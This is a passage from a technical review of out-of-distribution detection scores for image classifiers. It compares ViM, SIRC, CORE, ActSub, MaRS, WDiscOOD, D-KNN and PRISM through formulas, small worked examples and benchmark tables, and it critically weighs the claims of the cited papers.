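On ImageNet-O, SIRC does worse than the residual alone and 22 points worse than ViM. Yet SIRC and ViM have the same average FPR95, 25.61%, over the seven OOD sets tested on this network. For wrong ID predictions, FPR95 is 68.91% for SIRC and 86.87% for ViM. SIRC therefore has an overall advantage on BiT only if the user also wants to reject errors.

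The formula suggests why ImageNet-O is difficult for SIRC. SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt, which can be tiny on these confidently misclassified images. In the three-coordinate example, the input at (4, 1, 1.0) has a residual five standard deviations above average, but its U is only 0.02. If MSP is 0.99999, the residual must be about 12 standard deviations above average to raise U to 0.1.

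Rounding can make this worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the leading logit is far enough above the others, so U is zero however long the residual is. A program can avoid this by computing ln(1 − MSP) directly from the logits.

SIRC also depends on its estimates of the residual's mean and standard deviation. If a few odd ID images doubled the estimated standard deviation without moving the mean much, a residual that had been six standard deviations above average would be only three above it, and its multiplier would fall from 21 to 2. If the estimates are too low, ordinary images appear to have abnormal residuals. This could happen when the estimates come from training images, which tend to have shorter residuals.

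Xia and Bouganis used training images to set the constants a and b in their experiments, but they also allow validation images, which seem safer. Users can also lower a and raise b to make SIRC follow the softmax score more closely until the residual becomes very abnormal.

### A sum of probabilities and density ratios

Xia and Bouganis chose their formula for its shape and did not derive it from the costs of the task. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule. It rejects an image when

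(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − max P(y | x)) + c_out P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

Here P(y | x) is the true probability of class y for an ID image, and P_in and P_out are the probability densities of ID and OOD images. The constants c_in and c_out set the penalties for rejecting an ID image and accepting an OOD one. Because this rule is a sum and SIRC is a product, Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC may be suboptimal. The two differ most clearly when the classifier's maximum probability is 1, where the sum can still reject the image but SIRC can't.

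This does not justify ViM's sum. The density ratio can't be negative, and it is already close to zero for a typical familiar image if such images are rare among OOD inputs. It can therefore fall only slightly for an even more familiar image, which does little to offset a low maximum probability. But ViM's residual term is large even for a typical image, so an unusually short residual can lower the score substantially.

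Computing the optimal rule requires the density of OOD images, which is unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore replace P_in/P_out with an existing OOD score s, so that −1/s enters the sum. They tested this plug-in rule with the same residual and feature-size scores as SIRC. They measured the average penalty on accepted images as the rejection rate rises, with an accepted OOD image penalized three times as heavily as an accepted error.

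With the residual on BiT, the plug-in rule beat SIRC on five of eight OOD sets, including iNaturalist (0.162 against 0.175). It lost on OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and Textures, where it scored 0.252 against 0.219 for SIRC and 0.220 for MSP. These Textures scores are surprising, because the residual greatly helped SIRC on Textures when Xia and Bouganis tested a BiT with the same number of layers. The two groups may have computed the residual or prepared the images differently.

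In a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and Textures as OOD data, the plug-in rule with the residual scored 0.461, where lower is better. SIRC scored 0.355, barely worse than MSP at 0.350. The plug-in rule is optimal with the true density ratio, but it can perform considerably worse when a poor substitute is used. SIRC avoided most of this harm by limiting the residual's influence.

### A later test and a rule with two thresholds

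Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, retested SIRC and compared it with their alternative, which accepts an image only if its OOD score and its MSP each pass a separate threshold. A good score on one can't offset a failing score on the other, so an image with low confidence is rejected even if its residual is short.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B for ImageNet-1K. The table gives the share of accepted images that are OOD or misclassified, averaged over the possible acceptance levels and multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better.

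| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.59 | 368.07 | 241.44 | 98.15 |
| L | 205.79 | 345.83 | 355.94 | 214.35 |
| ViM | 270.50 | 359.40 | 299.90 | 139.83 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 198.86 | 354.72 | 245.16 | 102.87 |
| MSP and ViM, two thresholds | 198.39 | 321.09 | 231.73 | 81.86 |

SIRC does slightly better than MSP with CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on ImageNet. It still limits the harm on ImageNet, where ViM does much worse than both. Ordinary images with very long residuals could explain why SIRC falls slightly behind MSP there, and they may also explain ViM's poor FPR95 on DeiT.

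The two thresholds give the best result in every column, but the comparison favours them. At each acceptance level, Li and colleagues picked the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test images. A pair chosen this way can't do worse than either score alone, because one threshold can always be set low enough to have no effect.

They also ran a more realistic test with ReAct as the OOD score, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as OOD data and then applying them to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct with the share of ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Choosing both thresholds on the MNIST test itself would have given 31.9%, so the wrong thresholds lowered F1 by far more than the second score raised it.

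## Replacing the length of the residual with its direction or a weighted distance

ViM reduces everything outside the principal subspace to a single length. If q_i are the unit eigenvectors that ViM discards, then

r(x)² = Σ (q_i · (x − o))²

The sum gives every discarded direction the same weight, although training features vary more along some of them than along others. It also loses the direction of the residual, since reversing the residual doesn't change its length. And it doesn't depend on the predicted class. If an image that the classifier labels "tabby cat" had a residual typical of buses, r(x) would be the same as for a real cat with a residual of the same length. Several later scores use some of this information.

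### CORE compares directions within a class

*CORE* replaces the residual's length with a direction that depends on the predicted class. For an image with predicted class c, it first removes the component of the feature along that class's weight vector:

v(x) = x − (x · w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c

The remainder v(x) differs from ViM's residual. It lacks only one direction, w_c, so it still contains most of the principal subspace.

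During fitting, CORE averages the remainders of each class's training images and scales the average to length one, which gives a typical direction m_c for the class. For a new image, it computes the cosine of the angle between the image's remainder and the typical direction of the predicted class:

T(x) = v(x) · m_c / ‖v(x)‖

The last step standardises L(x) and T(x), using their means and standard deviations on ID training images, and adds them:

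CORE(x) = (L(x) − mean(L)) / sd(L) + (T(x) − mean(T)) / sd(T)

A higher value means a more familiar image.

The three-coordinate classifier from the earlier examples shows how this differs from ViM. Its first class has the weight vector (2, 0, 0), so the remainder of an image with that label consists of the image's second and third coordinates. Suppose the typical direction for the class is (0, 1, 0).

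| Input | Feature | L | r | α r − L (ViM) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0.4) | 8.00 | 0.4 | −1.60 | 0.93 |
| A with its remainder reversed | (4, −1, −0.4) | 8.00 | 0.4 | −1.60 | −0.93 |
| A with its remainder doubled | (4, 2, 0.8) | 8.02 | 0.8 | 4.78 | 0.93 |

ViM gives the first two inputs the same score, but CORE, which uses the residual's direction, rates the reversed one as much less familiar. The third input has a residual twice as long as A's, and ViM's score rises by more than 6. CORE rates it as very slightly *more* familiar than A, because the cosine, which doesn't depend on the residual's length, is the same and L is a little higher.

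### Results in five settings

*CORE* compares 17 scores on two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet-1K, with eight OOD sets for each network. The table gives AUROC in percent, with average FPR95 in the last column. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average | FPR95 |
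|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 66.3 |
| T | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 | – |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 59.2 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 | 62.2 |
| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 58.7 |

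CORE outperforms the better of its two parts by 1.8 to 3.6 points in all five settings. ViM improves on L by only one point on average and does worse than L on ViT-B/16. Its average FPR95 is also three points worse than L's.

On ResNet-50, most of CORE's advantage over ViM comes from images for which the residual's length is a poor indicator of whether they are out-of-distribution. On iNaturalist, ViM lowers AUROC from 91.3% for L to 86.5%, while CORE raises it to 95.2%. On SUN, ViM lowers it from 84.9% to 78.4%, while CORE raises it to 86.4%. On Textures, where the residual's length is most informative, ViM does slightly better than CORE, at 96.9% against 95.4%.

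These comparisons don't show that direction is better than length, because CORE also uses a different subspace, class labels and standardised scores. Standardising ViM's residual, or comparing directions class by class within ViM's own discarded subspace, would separate the effects of these changes.

### How much fitting data CORE needs

CORE's lead also depends on how much data is used to fit the scores. In the ImageNet settings above, every score that needs training images had about 1% of the training set, or 13 images per class. CORE estimates one direction per class, which takes few images, so using the full training set raises its AUROC by only 0.8 points on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and by 0.3 on Swin-B.

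ComboOOD gains much more, reaching 82.4%, 83.7% and 89.9% on the three ImageNet networks. If the ImageNet settings had used all the training data, as the CIFAR-100 settings already did, the five-setting averages would have been 85.8% for ComboOOD and 85.3% for CORE. CORE is therefore the better choice when data or memory is scarce, but its first place in the main comparison is partly due to the 1% limit. With all the data, CORE still has the highest average over the three ImageNet networks alone, at 87.9%.

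### Unfamiliar classes close to the training classes

*CORE* acknowledges that the cosine becomes less useful when the OOD classes are very similar to the training classes, since their remainders then point in similar directions. These are AUROC values for the closest OOD set in each setting:

| Network | OOD set | L | ViM | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
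| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | 70.3% | 63.1% | 67.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | SSB-hard | 71.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Swin-B | SSB-hard | 79.1% | 79.3% | 83.1% |

In four of the five rows, CORE does worse than L by 1.4 to 2.7 points, and ViM does worse by 6.4 to 9.0 points. Using the residual's direction therefore hurts detection on near-OOD images less than using its length does.

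### The standardised sum in practice

L typically ranges from 5 to 30 in these experiments, while a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. Adding the two without rescaling gives an average AUROC of 82.1%, 2.8 points below the standardised sum. On ResNet-50 the unscaled sum reaches 82.3%, almost the same as L alone. Rescaling each score to a common minimum and maximum works nearly as well as standardising, at 84.7%.

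Standardising doesn't guarantee the best weights, but performance varies little over a wide range of them. The average AUROC stays between 84.1% and 84.9% when the weight on L is between 0.3 and 0.7 of the total, and falls by about 2.4 points at weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The choice of logit score also matters little, provided that the score reflects the overall level of the logits. Replacing L with MaxLogit gives an average of 84.8%, while replacing it with MSP, which doesn't reflect that level, gives 82.5%.

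In the sum, a high L can offset a low cosine, just as high logits can offset a long residual in ViM. *CORE* is therefore inaccurate in describing the sum as a logical OR, in which either a low L or an unusual direction is enough to reject an image. Taking the smaller of the two standardised scores would be closer to an OR, but a smoothed version of that rule does worse than the sum in *CORE*'s tests, at 83.8%. Taking the larger score, which rejects an image only if both parts are low, gives 82.7%. Letting one score offset the other therefore seems to help on average.

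### Are the two parts independent?

*CORE* argues that the two parts fail on different images because they come from perpendicular components of the feature. But L uses the weight vectors of all classes, and the remainder is perpendicular only to that of the predicted class. The logit of any other class j is

l_j = w_j · (x − v(x)) + w_j · v(x) + b_j

and the second term is zero only if w_j happens to be perpendicular to the remainder. In the three-coordinate example, input A's second logit comes entirely from its remainder.

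L is nearly separate from the remainder only when the classifier is confident. To first order, L changes only with movement along the probability-weighted average of the class vectors. When the predicted class has a probability near one, this average is nearly w_c, so changes confined to the remainder hardly affect L. At input A, raising the second coordinate by 0.1 raises L by 0.0005. At input C, (1.5, 1.5, 0.4), where the two classes tie, the same change raises L by 0.1.

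Even complete geometric separation would not make the scores statistically independent, because quantities measured along perpendicular axes can still be correlated, as height and weight are on a scatter plot.

The measured correlations partly support the claim. The main text of *CORE* reports correlations of 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD images and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. The supplement reports correlations on ID images alone: 0.08 for ResNet-18, 0.49 for WideResNet, 0.32 for ResNet-50, 0.07 for ViT-B/16 and 0.06 for Swin-B. On these images, the two scores are nearly uncorrelated for ResNet-18 and both transformers but clearly correlated for WideResNet and ResNet-50.

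According to *CORE*, the score ranks only third on WideResNet because the correlation is higher there. The ablation doesn't fit this explanation well, because combining the parts helps most on WideResNet, where it gains 3.6 points over the better part alone.

As another check, the formula used earlier for the best sum of two independent, normally distributed scores predicts an AUROC of 91.3% from those of L and T on ResNet-50, but the measured value is 86.7%. In all five settings, the measured value is 3 to 5 points below the prediction. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over eight OOD sets, and sets that are hard for both scores would lower the measured average even if the scores were independent within each set. Still, the two scores seem to share more errors than expected from the geometric argument.

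The average cosine is higher for ID images than for OOD images, but the size of this gap also differs between networks. It is 0.05 to 0.09 on the convolutional networks, 0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B. One possible reason is that CORE doesn't subtract the training mean. In networks like ResNet-50, whose features can't be negative, the typical directions of all classes then share a large common part, so most cosines will be high whatever the image shows.

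### A subspace defined by the classifier

Zöngür and colleagues also measure a direction, but in a subspace that comes from the classifier's weights. Their score, ActSub, starts from the singular value decomposition

Wᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. The first k span what Zöngür and colleagues call the decisive subspace, and the others span the insignificant subspace. They choose k so that a training feature's components in the two subspaces have about the same average length. The insignificant subspace includes the classifier's null space as well as directions with small but non-zero effects, so it contains non-zero vectors even for networks such as ViT-B/16, whose null space may contain only the zero vector.

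Each component then feeds a different score. The decisive component goes through SCALE, an existing method that rescales activations to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better, and ActSub computes the log-sum-exp score from the resulting logits. For the insignificant component, ActSub finds the most similar insignificant components in a random 10% of the training images and takes the average cosine similarity, t. Written so that a higher value means a more familiar image, the full score is

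(−ln(1 − t))^λ × L_decisive(x)

The exponent λ sets the balance between the two parts. Zöngür and colleagues tune it on a held-out set of OOD images, so ActSub, unlike ViM, needs OOD data. They use 2 for ResNet-50, 1 for ViT-B/16 and 0.5 for a MobileNet.

Their experiments include a rare direct comparison of subspaces. They kept the cosine score the same and changed only the directions that it used. For PCA they kept 512 principal directions and computed cosines in the rest. The results are for ResNet-50, with NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD sets and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets:

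| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine in the PCA residual | 64.10% | 71.55% |
| Cosine in the PCA residual plus one direction | 65.68% | 90.62% |
| Cosine in the null space | 66.43% | 92.20% |
| Cosine in the insignificant subspace | 67.51% | 92.74% |
| L from the decisive component, with SCALE | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| ActSub | 84.24% | 96.96% |
| SCALE on the whole feature | 81.36% | 96.53% |
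| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |

When the score uses only the residual's direction, the PCA residual does far worse than the null space on far-OOD images. Nearly all of the difference disappears when the PCA residual also includes the one direction that raises all logits equally. On ResNet-50 this direction lies close to the directions of highest variance, so ordinary PCA puts it in the principal subspace and leaves it out of the residual.

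A cosine that includes one large, common component may work better because it recovers some information about the residual's length. If every feature has a component of about 10 along the common direction, a residual of length 1 tilts the vector by about 6° and one of length 5 tilts it by about 27°. Without the common component, scaling to unit length removes the difference in length between the two residuals. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits ViM's success with the length of PCA residuals on the same kinds of images.

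Adding the insignificant component's score to the decisive component's raises performance by 3.4 points on far-OOD images and lowers it by 0.7 points on near-OOD images. ViM shows the same pattern, with much larger losses on near-OOD images. Most of ActSub's near-OOD gain over plain SCALE comes from applying SCALE to only the decisive component, and hardly any comes from the insignificant component's score.

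ActSub's advantage doesn't extend to every network. On ViT-B/16, ActSub with SCALE had a far-OOD AUROC of 90.64%, below ViM's 92.84%, although the two were almost equal on near-OOD images. On MobileNet, the cosine in the insignificant subspace reached 96.42% on Textures but only 64.83% on Places.

### Weighting the discarded directions

A residual can also be unusual because it points in a direction along which training features hardly vary. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) replace the residual's length with a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions with less variation. They developed the score for medical images, where class labels may be scarce or unreliable.

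MaRS doesn't use PCA to find the residual. It trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature to 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Training uses only ID features. The residual e(x) is the feature minus its reconstruction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these residuals on ID data, with eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i, the score is

e(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ e(x) = Σ (u_i · e(x))² / λ_i

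where the sum on the right runs over all the eigenvectors. Dividing by λ_i measures each component relative to how much it normally varies. Suppose that the residual has a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another. Residuals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but their scores are 1 and 100.

MaRS has no logit term and needs no class labels. The same weighting would work for ViM's residual, by dividing each squared coordinate by its variance (its eigenvalue divided by the number of training images) and then summing. But this would make the score more sensitive to small samples, because dividing by underestimated variances would exaggerate ordinary differences between images.

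To test the idea, Di Salvo and colleagues used microscope images of cells in tissue as ID data and cell images from another kind of breast examination as OOD data. Fewer than a third of the residual directions accounted for over 90% of the ID variance. For each direction, they divided the mean squared OOD residual by the mean squared ID residual. This ratio measures how much OOD images deviate relative to ID images, and its average was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

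This ratio comes from a single, easy pair of datasets. The unweighted autoencoder residual already had an AUROC of 99.87% on the far-OOD images for this task, so the weights could improve it very little. The ratio doesn't show that harder OOD images also deviate most in low-variance directions.

The wider results are averages over five tests: three on tissue images, one on chest X-rays and one on skin lesions. All methods used features from a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on medical images.

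| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.80% | 88.02% |
| ViM | 57.36% | 81.05% |
| Autoencoder residual, ordinary length | 81.56% | 50.72% |
| PCA residual, ordinary length | 85.03% | 45.31% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 85.34% | 43.59% |
| MaRS | 86.01% | 42.72% |

Weighting raises the autoencoder's AUROC by 4.5 points. The weights may not account for the whole gain, because MaRS also takes its features from before the network's final normalisation step, which Di Salvo and colleagues found improves its results. MaRS beats a plain PCA residual by only one point, so much of the benefit of weighting makes up for the autoencoder's unweighted residual being worse than PCA's.

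Di Salvo and colleagues report that MaRS is significantly better than Mahalanobis++ (p < 0.05). Their test counts three training runs on the same five datasets as 15 paired results, although Mahalanobis++ gives the same values in every run. This is weak evidence for a lead of 0.7 points, because there are only five distinct test conditions and MaRS is slightly worse in two of them.

### Pairing the residual with a distance inside the subspace

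A distance inside the kept subspace can replace the logits as a measure of how closely an image matches the known classes. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a score so that it would also work on image encoders without a classification layer.

WDiscOOD first rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions within a class. It then uses linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate the class means relative to the variation within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean in the subspace of these directions, plus a weight times the distance to the mean of all training data in the remaining directions.

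Chen and colleagues keep 1,000 directions with a weight of 5 for ResNet-50, and 500 directions with a weight of 1 for a ViT. The means of 1,000 classes differ along at most 999 directions, so the subspace kept for ResNet-50 can hold all the differences between them. In that case, one common centre is enough for the remaining directions. For the ViT, the 500 kept directions may miss some of these differences.

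Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, use nearest-neighbour distances for both the principal and the residual part of a feature. They scale features to unit length, subtract the mean and split each feature into the two parts by PCA. They then add the mean back to each part and scale the result to unit length again. Their score, D-KNN, standardises the distance to the k-th nearest training feature for each part and averages the two with equal weight. Adding the mean before the second scaling preserves information about the residual's size, because a longer residual turns the vector further away from the mean.

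Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary nearest-neighbour distances miss unusual residuals because the principal directions dominate the distances. In their most striking example, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, FPR95 falls from 31.3% for ordinary nearest neighbours to 2.3% for D-KNN. But L has an FPR95 of 0.01% on those digits, so the logits can detect them without any residual.

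On ResNet-50 with seven ImageNet OOD sets, D-KNN had an average AUROC of 85.2%, against 84.1% for ViM and 80.5% for L. D-KNN's lead comes from ImageNet-O, on which L has an AUROC of only 41.7%. Without that set, the averages are 86.2% for D-KNN, 86.5% for ViM and 87.0% for L. D-KNN still has a clearly lower FPR95, at 51.4% against 60.5% for ViM and 58.1% for L.

In the same experiments, WDiscOOD has an average AUROC of only 70.7%, close to the Mahalanobis score's 68.4%. Chen and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, had reported that WDiscOOD outperformed their baselines, including ViM, on average over six of these seven OOD sets. Different network weights or settings could explain the conflict, but the result suggests that WDiscOOD's performance doesn't carry over reliably from one ResNet-50 to another.

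*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents PRISM, a score that uses features from several depths of the network. PRISM averages each chosen layer's output over the image, scales it to unit length and joins the results into one vector. PCA then keeps 512 directions. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean inside this subspace, multiplied by the squared length of the residual. Neither factor can be negative, so the product avoids the sign reversals that can occur when one factor is a logit score.

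Krumpl and colleagues tested PRISM on photographs, medical images and industrial images. Their ablation gives AUROC and, in brackets, FPR95:

| ID data | Class distance alone | Residual alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.94% (38.62%) | 76.39% (58.20%) | 89.88% (35.83%) |
| Medical | 91.42% (32.32%) | 95.72% (17.21%) | 94.86% (21.10%) |
| Industrial | 95.21% (16.05%) | 93.82% (20.30%) | 95.67% (14.02%) |

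The product beats both of its parts on both measures only for the industrial images. For the medical images, the residual alone is better. The product is still useful because a user doesn't have to know in advance which part will work, and its average AUROC is 93.47%, compared with 92.19% and 88.64% for the parts alone.

Averaged over all the benchmarks, including CIFAR, PRISM reached 93.92% and ViM 86.92%. PRISM used several layers and ViM only the last, so this gap doesn't show that a class distance is better than logits. Even PRISM's separate parts beat ViM on average across the large benchmarks, which Krumpl and colleagues attribute to the use of several layers.

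### What a score gains and loses without logits

Dropping the logits removes the dependence on their zero point and scale, and allows a detector to use a network that has no classifier. It also protects the residual from logits that carry little information. In the medical experiments of Di Salvo and colleagues, the PCA residual had an AUROC of 92.09% on tissue images from different scanners, while ViM had 45.84%, slightly worse than chance. ViM needed logits, so they trained a new linear layer on the fixed features, and MSP from that layer reached only 46.71%. Matching the means does nothing to prevent such logits from dominating the sum. (ViM and the separate residual may also have used different values of D, so the logits may not explain the whole difference.)

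The loss is greatest where L already works well alone. On an industrial task involving food-grade products in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, L has an AUROC of 94.09%, against 90.13% for PRISM, 84.68% for ViM and 54.68% for the residual alone. L also works well alone on the handwritten digits in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

A class distance makes up for some of this loss, but MaRS and D-KNN have no term for class membership. They measure whether a feature is unusual among all the training features, so an image that falls between two known classes may look ordinary. Such scores are also unlikely to flag wrong predictions on ID images, so that task would still require the logits.

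### Labels and storage

The scores differ in what they require during fitting and in what they must keep afterwards:

| Score | What it measures | What it stores | Labels for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Residual length and L | One projection matrix, an origin and α | No |
| CORE | Direction of the remainder and L | One direction per class and four constants | Yes |
| ActSub | Direction of the insignificant component and L from the decisive one | Two subspaces and a sample of training features | No |
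| MaRS | Weighted length of the autoencoder residual | An autoencoder and a covariance matrix | No |
| WDiscOOD | Distances to the nearest class mean and to the overall mean | Rescaling and projection matrices, class means | Yes |
| D-KNN | Nearest-neighbour distances in two views | Two versions of the training features | No |
| PRISM | Class distance times squared residual, over several layers | One projection matrix, class means and a covariance matrix | Yes |

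These methods differ greatly in how much storage they need. For ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet training set, the two sets of features that D-KNN compares take about 21 GB as 32-bit numbers. ActSub's 10% sample takes about 1 GB. Zöngür and colleagues also tried replacing the sample with cluster centres, one for every 1,000 training images, which would take about 10 MB. Far-OOD AUROC fell only from 96.96% to 96.85%, and near-OOD AUROC from 84.24% to 83.73%. CORE and ViM each need less than 10 MB.

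A user without labels could fit CORE by grouping the fitting images by predicted class, which CORE already uses when it scores an image. The typical directions would hardly change if the classifier labels most of its training images correctly. WDiscOOD and PRISM could use predicted classes in the same way if the network has a classifier, but with an encoder that has none, they would still need labels from another source.
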